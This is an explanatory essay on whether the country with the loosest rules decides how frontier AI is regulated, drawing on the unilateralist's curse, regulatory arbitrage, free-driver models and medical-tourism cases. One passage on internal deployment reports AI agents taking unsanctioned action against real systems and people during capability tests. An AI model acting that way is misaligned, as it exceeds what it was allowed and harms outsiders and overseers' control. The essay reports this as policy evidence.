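# Does the most permissive country decide how frontier AI is regulated?

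## What does it mean to say that the most permissive country decides?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence country by country, but a powerful AI model can affect people outside the country where it was built. Some people in AI policy infer that the country with the loosest rules may in practice set the rules for everyone. Suppose ten countries could each train a new, very capable model. Nine forbid the training run because their regulators judge that the model would make it too easy to break into computer systems or develop a biological weapon. The tenth allows it, so a company trains the model there, and people in all ten countries live with the consequences. The nine bans changed where the model was trained, and perhaps when, but did not prevent it from being trained.

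Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a similar case in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine twenty technologically advanced nations, each able to cool the earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the temperature drops for all of them. They also consider whether people who disagree about such a step could defer to the law. That may work inside one country, but they argue that deferring to national laws across borders would create "a new unilateralist situation between nations", in which the nation with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to allow it. They define a unilateralist situation as one where each member of a group can take a step, or spoil it, whatever the others do. In their model, honest disagreement is enough for the most optimistic judgement to prevail, even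 though nobody is reckless or greedy, and the danger grows with the number of governments that can say yes.

The tenth government "decides" only in the sense that it lets a company act, without ordering it to. Its permission is enough for the company to go ahead, but its refusal would not have stopped the company if one of the other nine countries had said yes. A government can also permit something without choosing to, because it has no rule against it or doesn't enforce the one it has.

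Permission is usually the default. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identifies are in binding law, and outside the EU none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The nine prohibitions in the example are therefore hypothetical, and the argument concerns what such prohibitions would achieve if governments enacted them.

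### What exactly a country permits

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call models and systems "general-purpose" if they can perform a wide variety of tasks. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, as Schwab and colleagues report. Few firms can afford to train one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of American firms producing them at five to ten.

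A model passes through several stages on its way into the world, and permission means something different at each.

**Training** is the process that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, using enormous amounts of data. Schwab and colleagues treat this as the stage that matters most for dangerous capabilities, because every product built on the model inherits them. Permission to train allows a developer to create the model, but in principle the model could then sit on a server and harm no one. It has also become hard to say where training ends. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, including techniques that let a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. A country that banned only the large initial run could leave much of this later work unregulated.

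**Internal deployment** is a developer's use of its own model before offering it to customers, or without ever doing so. It is easy to overlook because nothing has reached the market. In July 2026, two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, each published accounts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Tests differ somewhat from a developer's everyday use of a model, but these incidents suggest that a model can affect outsiders before it is on sale.

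**Sale** covers access through an app, or through a connection that lets other firms' software use the model over the internet. Here the ten countries keep most of their power, because permission to sell in one does not extend to the others. But a customer in a lenient country can still use the model against people in a strict one. Lawfare gives the example of a firm that wants to swing an election in a neighbouring country with misinformation from a model that has no safeguards. If the law at home forbids this, a holding company in Bermuda might run an algorithm licensed from a firm in Ireland.

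**Open-weight release** means publishing a model's trained parameters, so that anyone can copy, run and alter the model. One country's permission has the widest effect with this kind of release, because people in the other nine can download a file that a developer lawfully posted in the tenth, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Rules about places and rules about markets

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to carry out an activity, or where to base a firm, in order to fall under lighter rules. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, compares it to merchants who escaped a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. AI companies are fairly open that location is a choice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a response to a British consultation on AI and copyright in which OpenAI wrote of companies making "strategic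 decisions on where to train models".

Whether arbitrage works depends on what the rule applies to. A place-of-activity rule binds whoever trains or releases a model inside the territory, so a company that moves its training run abroad escapes it. A market-access rule binds whoever sells or offers a model in the territory, wherever it was developed, so moving doesn't help unless the company also gives up its customers there. The EU's AI Act contains a market-access rule. Its Recital 22, as *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes it, extends the Act to providers established in other countries where the output of their systems is "intended to be used in the Union". The stated purpose is to prevent circumvention.

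Of the two, market-access rules are much more useful to most governments. A state without a frontier developer cannot regulate a model's creation. As Schwab and colleagues put it, it has to govern models built elsewhere by companies it cannot license or tax. The outcome depends partly on how the company responds. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model the exchange as a game in which the company complies, evades the rule or withdraws from the market. In their model, a government that meets evasion either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Their example of withdrawal is Google and Meta leaving China rather than complying with its censorship laws. Firms can also respond to a large market's strict rules by adopting them worldwide (the "Brussels effect").

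In the ten-country case, however, a market-access rule gives limited protection. Suppose the nine strict countries refuse the model entry and the company accepts the loss. The model still exists in the tenth country, and a criminal there can use it against a hospital in one of the nine. The rule addresses harm from using the product within the nine countries, but not attacks from abroad or accidents during the developer's own testing.

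### The four conditions

Stated in full, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. The harm crosses borders.
2. One country's permission is enough for the training run or release to go ahead.
3. A developer able to act is in the permissive country or can get there.
4. The other countries can neither stop the act nor shield themselves from its effects.

The most permissive country decides for the rest if all four hold. A single failure defeats that conclusion, at least for the act and the kind of harm in question. The following sections test each of the four against actual cases.

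Much of the harm from AI falls in the country where it is used. If a model screens job applicants unfairly, the people it harms live where the employer uses it, and their own government can deal with the employer. The argument that the most permissive country decides has more force for the cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control that Bengio and colleagues include among their risks, though it also matters how the harm reaches other countries. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce it, but the material may then appear wherever the model is available. Keeping the model out of a country would therefore give some protection against that harm, but not against a cyberattack launched from elsewhere.

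The most permissive country decides only if its permission alone is enough, and it may not be. A training run may depend on chips from one country, a cloud provider from another and a parent company in a third. If each of those governments can withhold something essential, each has a veto, and the strictest supplier country could matter more than the most lenient host country. A government might also regulate what its companies do abroad.

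A country's permission matters only if a developer can act on it there, and the country with the loosest AI law may have no significant data centres. Schwab and colleagues write that developers build the most capable models mostly in the United States and China. They treat France and Canada as borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates of their computing effort put both below California's threshold as of the end of July 2026. The claim should therefore be that the most permissive *capable* country decides, and for now very few countries qualify. Having so few makes a rash permission less likely, but it also leaves everyone else dependent on a couple of governments. The number could grow if developers proved able to relocate.

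The last condition is the broadest. Other countries might withhold chips, threaten sanctions, block the product, or spend money on defences such as better-secured software. Some of these measures would prevent the act and others would only reduce its effects, so the condition will often be only partly met. The argument still applies to a country that can block a tenth of the damage, but probably not to one that can block nearly all of it.

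### Three ways a lenient country can matter

Developers may move to the most permissive country, developers already there may do what other countries forbid, or other governments may loosen their own rules in response. People often call all of these arbitrage, although strictly the term covers only the movement of developers.

The United States after January 2025 could be an example of all three. That month President Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures and transparency requirements. Lancieri and colleagues read the order as a possible invitation to companies to move operations to the US. They add that it raises the stakes for countries that want to keep stricter rules, which puts pressure on legislators. But several of the leading developers were already American and didn't need to relocate to come under the lighter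 rules, so a study that counted relocating companies would miss the effect on them.

Pressure on other governments works differently from the rest, because some of the nine countries in the ten-country case drop the prohibition themselves instead of being overruled. When governments competing for the same firms loosen their rules one after another, people call it a race to the bottom. Marwala warns of one in the United Nations University article, an opinion piece that offers no data. A government can feel this pressure even if no developer is ready to leave, as long as it believes one is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which opposes this line of reasoning, reports OpenAI's warning that arbitrage will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. It also calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. If that is right, some governments may be loosening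 their rules in response to a rival that is less permissive than they think.

### Who argues from the premise

Two groups that agree on little else both rely on the idea that national rules cannot hold alone. One of them, advocates of a global agreement, concludes that the rules must become international. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) says that without coordination, purely national and regional approaches "will not be enough", since AI can produce harms that spill across borders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller proposal for an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions. Members would be free to ban certain imports from uncertified countries and to restrict exports of specialised hardware to them. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists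 cross-border effects and regulatory arbitrage among four factors that give states a reason to act together.

Opponents of national rules draw the opposite lesson, that restraint at home gives up the lead and prevents nothing if others will build the technology anyway. President Trump has argued that strong regulation would let China seize the advantage, and in September 2026 he told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same month that a moratorium would make the US lose its competitive edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

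Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stands awkwardly between the two. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he wants developers to pace their work so that safeguards can keep up, but grants that slowing too much could let China close the gap. His plan begins with outside evaluators and coordination among companies in democratic countries, and becomes global only later.

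Part of this quarrel is over whether it matters who takes the step, which the aerosol example leaves out. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it. Trump and Johnson plainly do not believe that about frontier AI, and neither does Amodei. All three think a dangerous model is worse in Chinese hands than in American ones. Someone who holds that view can accept all four conditions and still prefer that their own country be the one to allow the step.

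People also dispute whether the others would build it anyway. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (The Conversation, 2026) contends that slowing AI development in the United States would also slow China's advances. If so, a permissive China could not simply carry on from where the United States stopped, and an American rule would also restrain developers outside the United States.

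## How quickly does the risk grow with the number of countries that can say yes?

Ten regulators who study the same proposed training run will probably disagree about whether it would benefit the world. Bostrom and colleagues give a simple formula for how often such disagreement lets a harmful project through. It applies to any group whose members can each act alone, so it can be used for national regulators. The formula assumes that the training run has a true value for the world, positive or negative, which nobody knows. Each regulator estimates that value with some random error and permits the run if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, so no regulator is biased towards permission.

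Call p the chance that a single regulator permits a run that is in fact harmful. It refuses with probability 1 − p. If the regulators err independently of one another, all N of them refuse with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, and at least one permits the run with probability

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

Suppose a run's true value is one standard deviation below zero, where the standard deviation measures how far regulators' estimates typically stray from the truth. If their errors follow a bell curve, a regulator will mistake this run for a beneficial one 15.9 percent of the time, so a single regulator would decide correctly about five times in six. The middle column of the table shows how the risk of a mistaken approval grows as more countries gain the power to say yes, and the right-hand column shows the same for a run twice as harmful.

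| Countries that can permit the run | At least one permits it (true value −1) | At least one permits it (true value −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 5% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

Much of the growth in risk comes early. The second country adds 13 percentage points, nearly as much as the eleventh through twentieth combined. The problem is much worse for projects that a competent regulator could misjudge than for obviously terrible ones. Still, an endnote to the 2013 working version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) proves that the probability of at least one country saying yes approaches certainty as the number of countries grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong a regulator can be.

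Even if only a few countries can say yes, the risk grows with each harmful run they have to judge. If two regulators each judge five harmful runs in succession, with independent errors each time, they make ten judgements, and the chance that at least one run gets through is again 82 percent. In practice, a regulator that got the last decision right is probably more likely to get the next one right, so this figure is too high, but it is hard to say by how much.

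### Shared errors and missing data centres

The 82 percent figure for ten countries assumes that regulators make errors independently, but they read the same research, rely on some of the same safety tests and hear from the same companies. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to about 54 percent. If all ten make exactly the same error, it falls to 15.9 percent, the same as for a single regulator, because they are all right or wrong together.

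However, correlation only removes the danger that one regulator is more optimistic than the rest. If every regulator underestimates the same danger because the whole field does, p itself rises, and one country may be enough to cause the harm.

Many of the ten may also be unable to host a frontier training run. Suppose each has an independent 10 percent chance of being able to. Then a given country has about a 1.6 percent chance of being both capable and mistaken, and the chance that at least one of the ten is both is about 15 percent. If developers could relocate freely, the figure would return to 82 percent, since they could take their chips, money and staff to whichever country had said yes. The real risk for frontier AI lies somewhere between, depending on how many countries are capable and how easily developers can move, which later sections examine. Other formal work doesn't settle where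 it lies either. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theoretic study of users, developers and regulators, leaves out relocation and lists competition between regulatory blocs among the things researchers still need to model.

The same formula describes the opposite mistake, in which a beneficial training run is blocked because several countries can each veto it. A run with a true value of +1 that needed ten independent permissions would be blocked 82 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example.

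### Would a careful regulator correct for this?

So far each regulator has acted on its own estimate as if nobody else were deciding. A more careful regulator would notice that its permission changes the outcome only if every other country has refused. If they have all refused, its own favourable estimate is probably wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues take the remedy from auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize, so a sensible bidder offers less than its own estimate. They calculate the best threshold for permitting a run when projects are as likely to be good as bad and a regulator's error is typically as large as the stakes. With two regulators, each should permit a run only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four, the threshold is 1 standard deviation. In the worked example, four regulators using that threshold would let the harmful run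 through about 9 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that people often forget that the curse depends on agents who aren't fully rational. It imagines fifteen agents whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time. A fully rational agent with a favourable impression would act only about 15 percent of the time. A harmful project would then go ahead in about 43 percent of cases, compared with 99 percent if everyone followed their own impression. But a good project would fail to go ahead about 18 percent of the time. A majority vote among the same fifteen would make either mistake less than 2 percent of the time, so deciding together works much better than individual caution.

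*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, some of them elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants had the same goal but different information, and any of them could impose a risky event on the group. They usually did so too often. But they disliked the thought of being solely to blame for a bad outcome, and this held them back when only a few people could act and those people knew the stakes were high.

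Frontier AI fits that description for now, which is mildly encouraging. But a government may feel less exposed than a participant in an experiment. It can share the blame with the company that trained the model, and if it never passed a law on the matter, it may not think it has decided anything.

### When countries want different things

Regulators who want the same outcome can at least pool their evidence, but governments often want different outcomes. A country with a large AI industry gains jobs and tax revenue from a risky model, and a country with a hostile neighbour may accept more danger in return for a military advantage. Better evidence won't necessarily change either country's decision.

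The economist Martin Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, modelled this kind of disagreement for cooling the earth with reflective particles. Each country has a preferred amount of cooling, but the planet can have only one amount. He put the cost at perhaps a few billion dollars a year, which any determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford. If no country can stop another, the country that wants the most cooling sets the amount, and every other country gets more than it wants. Weitzman calls that country the free driver, in contrast to the free rider, who leaves others to pay for something expensive.

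A frontier training run may cost a similar amount, but a company usually pays for it. The government only has to allow the run, and spends almost nothing up front. In that respect, AI may fit the free-driver model even better than geoengineering does.

Weitzman then asks which level would be best for everyone taken together. There are two ways to get it wrong, too much and too little, and he assumes that too much is worse. Say it is k times as bad as too little by the same margin. Let F be the share of the world's people who already have as much as they want or more. A small increase in the level costs each of them k units and gives everyone else one unit, so the total loss changes by

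kF − (1 − F).

The increase is worth making as long as this is negative, which is true when the share of people who want more is above k/(k + 1). Weitzman's voting rule therefore requires that share of the voters to approve any increase, and lets the remaining share bring the level down again. Weitzman gives the resulting majorities in a later talk, *Thinking about SG* (2018). An increase needs two thirds of the vote if too much is twice as bad as too little, three quarters if it is three times as bad, and four fifths if it is four times as bad.

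An AI version of this could have ten countries of equal size and a scale from 1 to 10 for how powerful a model anyone may train. The countries' preferred limits are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each country considers a step above its preferred limit three times as bad as a step below it. Without an agreement, the most permissive country, the free driver, sets the limit at 10. Under the three-quarters rule, eight countries would vote to go from 2 to 3, but only seven would vote to go from 3 to 4, so the limit stays at 3. The countries' total loss is 37 units at a limit of 3, compared with 135 at 10.

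This result holds only if every country weighs the two errors in the same proportion and losses rise in a straight line. Neither seems likely for AI. The countries keenest on powerful models tend to be the ones that think falling behind is the greater danger, and the damage from a model that helps people build biological weapons could rise very steeply past some point. Weitzman himself calls the proposal naive and admits that he has no good answer to why a country would accept such a limit on its sovereignty, which is a problem for any treaty.

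Who gets to vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a simple majority among those able to act, but they note that two of three capable agents might favour a project that almost all of the millions of people affected oppose. A vote among the countries that can train frontier models would likewise leave out most of the people who bear the risk.

The free driver gets its way only if the others can't undo what it does. Weitzman assumes they can't, because counteracting geoengineering is difficult. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) drops this assumption. In its example, hot countries want two degrees of cooling and cold countries want one degree of warming. Their opposing efforts total three units but lower the temperature by only a third of a degree. They could have achieved the same result jointly with a third of a unit, so both sides have a reason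 to cooperate.

People don't necessarily take that opportunity. *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Tavoni, 2020) found clear free-driving in a laboratory experiment. The ability to counteract others led to heavy losses and very unequal payoffs. A government that spends heavily on cyber defences because of a model trained abroad is in a somewhat similar position. Its spending may reduce the damage, but an agreement might have been cheaper.

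### How a race to the bottom differs

In both of these models the strict countries keep their prohibitions, whereas in a race to the bottom they loosen them.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race of this kind, which Stuart Armstrong and colleagues modelled in 2016. Several competitors each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows them down, so cutting it improves a competitor's chance of winning and gives the others a reason to cut too. How far they go depends partly on their enmity, meaning how much each minds a rival's victory compared with a disaster. The competitors in the model are developers, but governments could reason the same way about their rules.

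The difference affects what would help, because regulators who disagree about the facts can share their evidence. A country in a race may permit a model it knows is dangerous, and it needs some assurance that its rivals will hold back too. A permissive country can also affect the others before it acts. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) suggests that a credible threat of unilateral geoengineering may lead other countries to coordinate a deployment first. Similarly, strict governments might agree to a supervised training run because they expect an unsupervised one elsewhere.

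The two problems can also combine. Suppose fear of falling behind makes every regulator in the worked example half a standard deviation more favourable to the run. The chance that a single regulator permits it rises from 16 to 31 percent, and with only two capable countries, the chance that at least one permits it rises from 29 to 52 percent. A race could therefore do considerable damage even if the number of capable countries stayed very small. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that governments already behave somewhat like this, saying they support responsible AI while putting off concrete constraints.

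### Lone movers have often been right

In all the examples so far, the project was harmful. If the project is good, having several countries that can say yes helps. A single regulator would wrongly refuse a run with a true value of +1 about 16 percent of the time, but two independent regulators would both refuse it less than 3 percent of the time. Whether the world is better off with many possible hosts depends on how many proposed projects are good and how much harm the bad ones do.

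Past cases seem to support going ahead alone, as Bostrom and colleagues concede in their 2016 paper. They propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone able to act alone should become less willing to do so, but admit it is "not at all clear" that the principle would have done good in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought this was wrong. In the 2013 version, they went further and called it embarrassing that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church.

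*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, bases its case on that concession. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure not to act alone, including loyalty to friends and the threat of lawsuits and prison, and that a general rule of conformity would only add to it. The post allows for special caution in areas such as weapons technology, but says the dangers there are already well known. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should argue from the specific harm it would do.

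This is a good objection to a general rule, but I don't think it carries over easily to governments and AI.

 

Galileo and Ellsberg faced institutions that punished dissent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that in such conditions the curse may have done some good by offsetting excessive deference. An AI developer today faces few prohibitions in most countries, so there is less deference to offset. Commenters on the LessWrong post add that the formula assumes everyone aims at the common good. The officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were arguably protecting themselves, so Ellsberg's case is weak evidence about honest disagreement.

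The past may also be a poor guide because of luck. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues point out that the many successes of lone inventors may not be independent. They could amount to one large gamble on science and innovation that happened to succeed.

The risk depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse a mistake. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting and thought they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat at first kept quiet about his idea for a nuclear chain reaction, but told a colleague when war broke out, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but this didn't undo what he had started. Commenters on the LessWrong post think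 the effects of modern technology are increasingly global and permanent, though one of them replies that people in every age could have said the same.

The size of the possible harm and the chance of catching it in time matter, as well as whether the action can be reversed. Irreversibility alone can't be the test, since the leak of the Pentagon Papers was irreversible too. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch that problem. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where such checks are weak or missing, and he names future AI as a case of all three.

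By that standard, permission to train a model is less dangerous than permission to publish it. After training, the developer can still test, restrict or delete the model, provided it hasn't already caused harm during the tests. The developer can't restrict or delete copies that other people have downloaded.

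## What happened when banned medical procedures moved to permissive countries?

One lenient country can undo other countries' bans only if people can get there to use its permission. In several well-documented medical cases, a few specialists took a skill they already had to a country with looser or vaguer rules, and patients followed. These procedures mostly affect the patient and any resulting child, so they are good evidence about whether people can reach a permissive country but much weaker evidence about harm that crosses borders.

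### An embryo made in New York

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a little DNA. Children inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe or fatal disease. Mitochondrial replacement combines the parents' main genetic material with healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg. Doctors can move the mother's chromosomes before fertilisation (spindle transfer) or both parents' chromosomes just after it (pronuclear transfer).

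In September 2016 news broke of the first birth after spindle transfer. The parents, from Jordan, had lost two children to an inherited mitochondrial disease. Their doctor, John Zhang, ran a fertility clinic in New York with branches in Mexico, and the press quoted him as saying he went to Mexico because "there are no rules" there. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017) disagreed in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*. Mexico had no law specifically on assisted reproduction, but its health regulations allowed research on assisted fertilisation only to overcome infertility that nothing else could solve. Because this mother could conceive, on their reading the team had broken federal rules and could face a fine of up to about $62,000.

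Zhang's team then published its own account. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano noted in a correction that the team had worked on the eggs in New York and shipped a frozen embryo to Guadalajara. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* (Johnson and Bowman, 2022) reports that the two legal scholars then concluded that the Mexican rules could not apply to what the team had done. The boy was healthy at seven months. His parents have since declined further tests of his mitochondrial DNA unless he would benefit medically.

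The work in New York gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grounds to act. In a letter to Zhang, the FDA (2017) classed the altered embryo as a biological drug. He had needed the agency's permission to use it in people, and his export to Mexico met none of the exemptions. By then he could not have obtained permission, because Congress has barred the agency since December 2015 from accepting applications for trials involving heritable changes to embryos.

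That bar probably didn't drive the team to Mexico, though. The child was born on 6 April 2016, so the team must have made the embryo by about the middle of 2015, before the bar existed. The team more likely went because of the older duty to apply for a trial. It is disputed whether they knowingly evaded that duty. A critic charged that the arrangement showed an intent to breach FDA guidelines, and *Response first birth following spindle cell transfer* rejects that charge.

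In April 2016, Zhang asked the FDA for a meeting about a trial. He promised not to use the technique in the United States again to support treatment abroad until the agency authorised a trial. The FDA declined the meeting. In a letter the following year, it objected that his businesses were still advertising the technique, including as "a cure for Mitochondrial Disease". The agency asked how he would correct the problem but imposed no penalty, and Johnson and Bowman found no further action. Leigh Turner, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, told Gizmodo that the company could carry on only through "regulatory arbitrage", by relocating entirely to another country.

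### Kyiv and Athens

Zhang instead found a partner abroad, Valery Zukin of the Nadiya clinic in Kyiv. Zukin had used pronuclear transfer there to treat an infertile woman, who gave birth in January 2017. The two groups formed a joint company, which charged Ukrainians about $8,000 and foreigners about $15,000, according to Johnson and Bowman. KPBS (2018), an American public broadcaster, reported that patients had come from Britain, Brazil and Israel and that the company was marketing the service to American women. The company's entry in a public trial registry, ISRCTN's *Clinical trial for the treatment of infertility due to poor oocyte quality* (2019), describes exporting frozen eggs and sperm to Kyiv for the laboratory work, so a patient could have her eggs collected elsewhere.

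Ukrainian law was unclear on mitochondrial replacement. Clinics needed a licence and had to meet technical standards, but the standards did not mention the technique. A professional society gave the Kyiv clinic ethical approval in 2015. The bioethics commission of the National Academy of Sciences approved the work only in December 2018, almost two years after the first birth. The commission told Johnson and Bowman that nobody could learn how the technique affects children without trying it on consenting patients. This is a serious argument for having at least one permissive country, provided that the clinic there collects and publishes the evidence.

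The Kyiv clinic has published little. Johnson and Bowman count at least nine births there, and a genetically related child was a large benefit for couples whose ordinary fertility treatment had repeatedly failed. But preliminary data from 2019 showed no better success rates among older women, and the joint company's report recommended against offering them the procedure. The clinic enrolled 29 women in a separate study between 2015 and 2019 but didn't register it until 2021. The study's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Whole cytoplasmic replacement at zygote stage* (2021), contains no results and lists the war as the reason the study stopped.

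A Spanish company, Embryotools, chose Greece for a similar trial. Spanish law permits four fertility techniques and requires a favourable report from a national commission for any other. The Greek regulator approved the trial in 2016 under its existing powers. It kept to that decision even after Greece's bioethics commission advised against such trials.

Twenty-five infertile couples took part in the Greek trial, and the team reported six children. In one child, the mother's own mitochondrial DNA had risen from under 1 percent in the embryo to between 30 and 60 percent at birth. None of the mothers had a history of mitochondrial disease, so the rise did not expose this child to a known fault. In a family with the disease, a similar rise might have defeated the purpose of the treatment. Other researchers know about this risk because the team followed the children and published the results.

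### Eight children in Newcastle

Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and decides on each patient individually. It had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025 (HFEA, 2025).

That month the Newcastle team published its first results. Newcastle Hospitals reported eight children, including identical twins, born to seven women, with another pregnancy under way. Sources differ on how many women the clinic treated, possibly because some had not finished treatment. The HFEA reports 25. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, count 22 who had "commenced or completed" the transfer, and Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after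 mitochondrial donation in the UK* counts 19.

All eight children were healthy at birth. The team found no faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of them. In the other three, it made up at most 20 percent of the mitochondrial DNA in blood or urine, well below the 80 percent at which these faults cause disease. Three children had later health problems, including a heart-rhythm disorder that responded to treatment. The team doesn't think the faulty DNA caused these problems, but says only longer follow-up could reveal a pattern.

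Some specialists are less impressed. Joanna Poulton, a mitochondrial geneticist at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that the study left it unclear whether the technique was better than testing ordinary embryos and choosing the healthiest. In the Newcastle programme, 36 percent of the women who had pronuclear transfer became pregnant, compared with 41 percent of those who had embryo testing. The two groups aren't really comparable, though, because the clinic offers the transfer only to women whom testing is unlikely to help. Another expert expected that a baby would eventually be born with enough faulty DNA to cause disease. UA.News, relaying a report by the health news site STAT, wrote in *New UK data raise questions about MRT risks* that by 2026 some scientists and ethicists were reconsidering whether preventing mitochondrial disease was the best first use of the technique.

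The permissive route was quicker. Zhang's patient had her child before Britain had licensed a single clinic, and Johnson and Bowman, writing in 2021, still knew of no patient treated in Newcastle. But the British route produced evidence that doctors elsewhere can use, and it spread expertise lawfully. Mary Herbert, who led the Newcastle research, moved to Australia in 2023 and now leads the mitochondrial donation work there, according to Monash University's *July 2025 update* (2025). Australia has changed its law to allow the treatment.

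### Edited embryos in China and Russia

In 2003 Zhang's team reported a pregnancy in China after pronuclear transfer, though none of the three fetuses survived. The Chinese health ministry quickly issued guidelines that prohibited using the technique or gene editing to treat infertility. But the guidelines were not criminal law, and the ministry's main sanction was to take away a clinic's licence.

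The work of Chinese scientist He Jiankui exposed that weakness in November 2018, when a journalist revealed that his team had edited a gene called *CCR5* in human embryos and that twins had been born. A third child was born later. The fathers carried HIV, and He Jiankui said the change would protect the children from infection. Other scientists objected that the risk was far too great for so little benefit, and that the ethical review and the parents' consent were inadequate. The team never published a full scientific report, and little is known about the children's health.

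He Jiankui created gene-edited babies in China rather than going abroad, although China already prohibited this. The authorities had little means of punishing him. Revoking a clinic's licence would not have affected him, since he was not a physician, and the doctors who transferred the embryos were apparently unaware of the editing. Prosecutors instead charged him and two colleagues with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. A year later China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, with a sentence of up to seven years.

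Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, announced in June 2019 that he intended to edit embryos, at first to protect children from HIV and later to prevent inherited deafness. Russian law did not mention the procedure. In October, under pressure from abroad, the health ministry decided that it could not approve embryo editing because the technique was not on its list of permitted fertility treatments. Rebrikov said he would not proceed without approval. Johnson and Bowman point out that this indirect reasoning did not make embryo editing illegal, but it was enough to stop him.

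In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with about $30 million in funding, had been considering countries that might allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it was doing laboratory research and would not attempt a pregnancy unless it could show the method was safe. The American bar on embryo trials does not prevent that laboratory work, so a company could do most of the development in the United States and go abroad only for the trials.

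### Stem-cell clinics at home and abroad

Many more people have paid for unproven stem-cell treatments. Doctors have long used stem cells in bone-marrow transplants, but clinics also sell them for conditions such as arthritis, stroke and blindness without good evidence that they work. *Korean deaths spark inquiry*, a 2010 news article in *Nature*, describes how the South Korean company RNL Bio sent customers to clinics in Japan and China for infusions that it could not legally give them at home. Two customers died after treatment, one of them in Kyoto. Japan had no specific law for such clinics at the time, but in 2014 it began requiring them to submit treatment plans for review.

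Some patients harmed by procedures abroad need treatment when they return home. *Glioproliferative Lesion of the Spinal Cord as a Complication of "Stem-Cell Tourism"* (Berkowitz, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes a man who had stem-cell injections in China, Argentina and Mexico after a stroke. He developed a growth on his spine that left him unable to walk, and doctors in the United States had to treat it. Genetic tests showed that the growth consisted mainly of someone else's cells.

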